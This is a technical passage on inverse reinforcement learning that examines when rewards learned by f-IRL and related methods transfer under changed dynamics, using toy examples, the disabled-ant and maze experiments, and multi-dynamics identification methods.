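The theorem assumes that the learned reward has the same best policy as the true one. f-IRL only tries to make the state distributions equal, and Ni and colleagues assume that a reward learned this way meets the theorem's condition.

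Different policies can produce the same state distribution. On the ring with a random start, a learner that moves either way at random has the same state distribution as a demonstrator that always moves clockwise, so a reward of zero would satisfy f-IRL's objective.

This demonstrator breaks another of the theorem's conditions, though. No reward on states could make it prefer clockwise moves everywhere, because state 1 would have to be worth more than 2, state 2 more than 0, and state 0 more than 1. If the demonstrator does maximise a reward on states, with the same dynamics and temperature as the learner, we can prove the missing step:

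1. Under r, the demonstrator's policy earns at least as much reward plus entropy bonus as the learner's. Both spend the same time in each state, so their rewards are equal, and the demonstrator's policy must be at least as random.
2. Under r', the same argument with the agents exchanged shows that the learner's policy is at least as random as the demonstrator's.
3. The two policies are therefore equally random, and the learner's policy is also best for r. The best policy is unique, so the two agreee in every state they visit.

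f-IRL has a sound basis for reward transfer, but the proof doesn't cover direct matching. Its first step assumes that the learner's policy produces the demonstrator's state distribution under P_E, while direct matching produces that distribution under P_L.

In the two-state world, direct matching makes the learner choose "go" half the time when the demonstrator's "go" works half the time and the learner's always works. If both actions remain available in B but have no effect there, the reward that produces this policy has the same value in A and B, because a learner with no preference picks each action equally often. The fitted reward compensates for the difference in dynamics and carries no information about the demonstrator's goal.

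Under P_E, the same recording leads to the opposite result, and the learned reward for B rises to the network's limit. A third agent whose "go" works only one time in ten would choose "go" half the time with the first reward and almost always with the second.

The temperature also matters. Zhang and colleagues consider a demonstrator that maximises reward without an entropy bonus, and a reward fitted with SAC, which includes one. The fitted reward then contains an extra term,

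γα E[ln π(a'|s')],

which depends on the demonstrator's policy and so on its dynamics. They recommend fitting the reward with PPO and using SAC only to train the new policy. However, without an entropy bonus, a best policy shows which action is best but not by how much. Equal policies then no longer imply Q' = Q − φ, which their argument takes for granted. Ni and colleagues avoid the mismatch by training their demonstrators with SAC, at the same temperature as f-IRL.

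### The ant with two disabled legs

The main experimental evidence comes from a test that Fu and colleagues designed and Ni and colleagues repeated. The demonstrator is a normal ant that runs forward. The researchers learn a reward from its demonstrations, then shrink and disable two of the ant's legs and train a new policy on that reward. The table shows the returns that Ni and colleagues report for the disabled ant.

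| What was transferred | Return | Share of the true reward's result |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL's policy | −29.9 | below 0 |
| AIRL's reward | 130.3 | 41% |
| f-IRL's reward | 141.1 | 45% |
| MaxEnt IRL's reward | 145.5 | 46% |
| True reward | 315.5 | 100% |

The learned rewards contain information that the policy doesn't. In the AIRL experiment, the best policy for the normal ant runs sideways, but the disabled ant turned to face forward and crawled on its two hind legs. It could not have learned this movement from the recorded actions.

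The three rewards' scores are too close to rank the methods, and only two of the scores come from the same study. Ni and colleagues copied the AIRL and GAIL figures from the earlier paper because they couldn't reproduce AIRL's result. They also seem to have copied the wrong number for GAIL. In Fu and colleagues' table, −29.9 is GAIL's score in a maze, and its score on the disabled ant is −58.8. The true-reward figure also matches the earlier paper's. The policy behind that figure was trained with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which could explain part of the gap to the learned rewards.

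Ni and colleagues also report a return of 232.5 for f-IRL, 74% of the true reward's result, from the best single run with up to 50 demonstrations. The other methods' figures stayed the same, so this return isn't evidence that f-IRL is better. The number of demonstrations used for the 141.1 return is also unclear, since the paper gives it as 16 in one place and 32 in another.

We also don't know why training on the learned rewards earned less than half as much as training on the true one. One possible reason is that a normal ant never crawls, so the recordings contain few of the postures the disabled ant needs, and the network has to extrapolate to them. This problem doesn't arise in the theorem, which assumes exact knowledge of the best policy in every state.

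In the maze test, a point had to reach a goal after the researchers moved a wall from one side to the other. Only AIRL with a reward that depended only on the state reached the goal consistently. The transferred GAIL policy and the rewards that depended on both state and action led the point along the old route, which was now blocked.

Since both tests fitted the reward under P_E, they don't show whether one fitted by direct matching would survive a further change of dynamics.

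### Two routes to a goal

In the maze, the old route is blocked and the learner has to find another. Choosing well is harder when the old route is still open but has become risky. Suppose an agent has four steps and earns a reward of 1 for each step that ends in an absorbing goal. It can reach the goal on the second step by going through A, or on the third by going through B1 and B2. The demonstrator always goes through A and earns 3. The learner can also enter A, but half the time it then enters a permanent failure state.

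| Behaviour | Share of the four steps in each state | Total variation | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator, through A | A 1/4, goal 3/4 | 0 | 3 |
| Learner, through A | A 1/4, goal 3/8, failure 3/8 | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| Learner, detour | B1 1/4, B2 1/4, goal 1/2 | 0.5 | 2 |

The route through A is the closer match, but the detour earns more. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is also lower for the route through A, at 0.16 against 0.27. This is consistent with the return bound, because a closer match lowers the maximum loss but not necessarily the actual loss. The bound allows a loss of up to 1.5 for the route through A and up to 2 for the detour, while the actual losses are 1.5 and 1.

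A Wasserstein distance can favour the detour if failure is far enough from the goal. If A and B1 are one unit apart, and B2 and the goal are also one unit apart, the detour is at a distance of 0.5. The route through A is farther away than this if failure is more than 4/3 units from the goal. A robot lying on its back may well be that far from the goal, but it depends on how we measure distance.

With the true reward, the learner would take the detour, which is the best case for reward transfer. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the recording provides this reward, because most of the states aren't linked. The start leads to A and B1, which links those two, but every other state leads to only one next state and so adds no links. A reward of 1 for passing through A and 0 for reaching the goal would fit the demonstrator just as well as the true reward, because both make the route through A worth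 exactly 1 more than the detour.

We can also work out what f-IRL would learn under P_E if each state has its own reward, starting at zero. Only two runs are possible. Compared with the detour, the demonstrator's run visits A and the goal one more time each, and B1 and B2 one fewer time each. Every update therefore raises the rewards of A and the goal and lowers those of B1 and B2, all by the same amount. After training, the rewards are c in A and the goal, −c in B1 and B2, and 0 in the failure state, for some positive c. MaxEnt IRL updates the rewards in the same direction.

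Under the learner's dynamics, the route through A then earns c + 1.5c = 2.5c, while the detour earns −2c + 2c = 0. The learner therefore takes the risky route, as it would under direct matching. The failure state's value of 0 happens to be correct here, so the mistake comes from giving A a reward that should go only to the goal.

A wrong reward for the unseen failure state can be enough to cause a mistake. Suppose the learned reward is correct in every other state, but a neural network extrapolates a value x for failure. The route through A then earns 1.5 + 1.5x, and the learner prefers it whenever x is above 1/3. The demonstrations would not correct this error because the demonstrator never fails.

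*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, with one start distribution and one set of dynamics, two rewards on states and actions produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ only by shaping and by changes in states the best policy never visits. Making the reward depend only on states removes most of the shaping if the states are linked, but it can't supply values for states the demonstrator never visits.

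### Recordings under more than one set of dynamics

Kang describes a method from econometrics that resolves the ambiguity by taking the reward of one action in each state as known, for example by assuming that doing nothing has zero reward. The demonstrator's choices then determine the rest of the reward. The method needs recorded actions, and someone has to know the correct reward for that one action in each state.

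Another way is to record the demonstrator under different dynamics. Villin and colleagues cite earlier results showing that two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can be enough. In the example with two routes, suppose we also record a second demonstrator that wants the same thing as the first but fails at A half the time. It prefers the detour, which contradicts the reward that f-IRL learned from the first recording.

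The second recording is even more informative if the demonstrators choose with an entropy bonus. At a temperature of 1, the first demonstrator takes the route through A 73% of the time, because that route is worth 1 more than the detour. The second takes it 38% of the time, because for them it is worth 0.5 less. If the chance of failure at A is q, the value of the route through A minus that of the detour is linear in q for any reward on states. From the two recordings, we can work out that this difference is 1 − 3q, so a learner should take the detour if it fails at A more than a third of the time. We can choose between the routes even though we still don't know the reward of each state separately.

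In this world, the states alone show which route the demonstrator chose. Villin and colleagues analyze the more usual setting, where actions are also recorded. Their method has the demonstrator act once under each available set of dynamics, then repeatedly selects the set where a new demonstration should add the most information about the reward. After n rounds, the loss from using the learned reward falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, regardless of how many sets of dynamics are available. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

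The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the demonstrator's temperature is known. If the dynamics are outside the available set, the loss may never reach zero.
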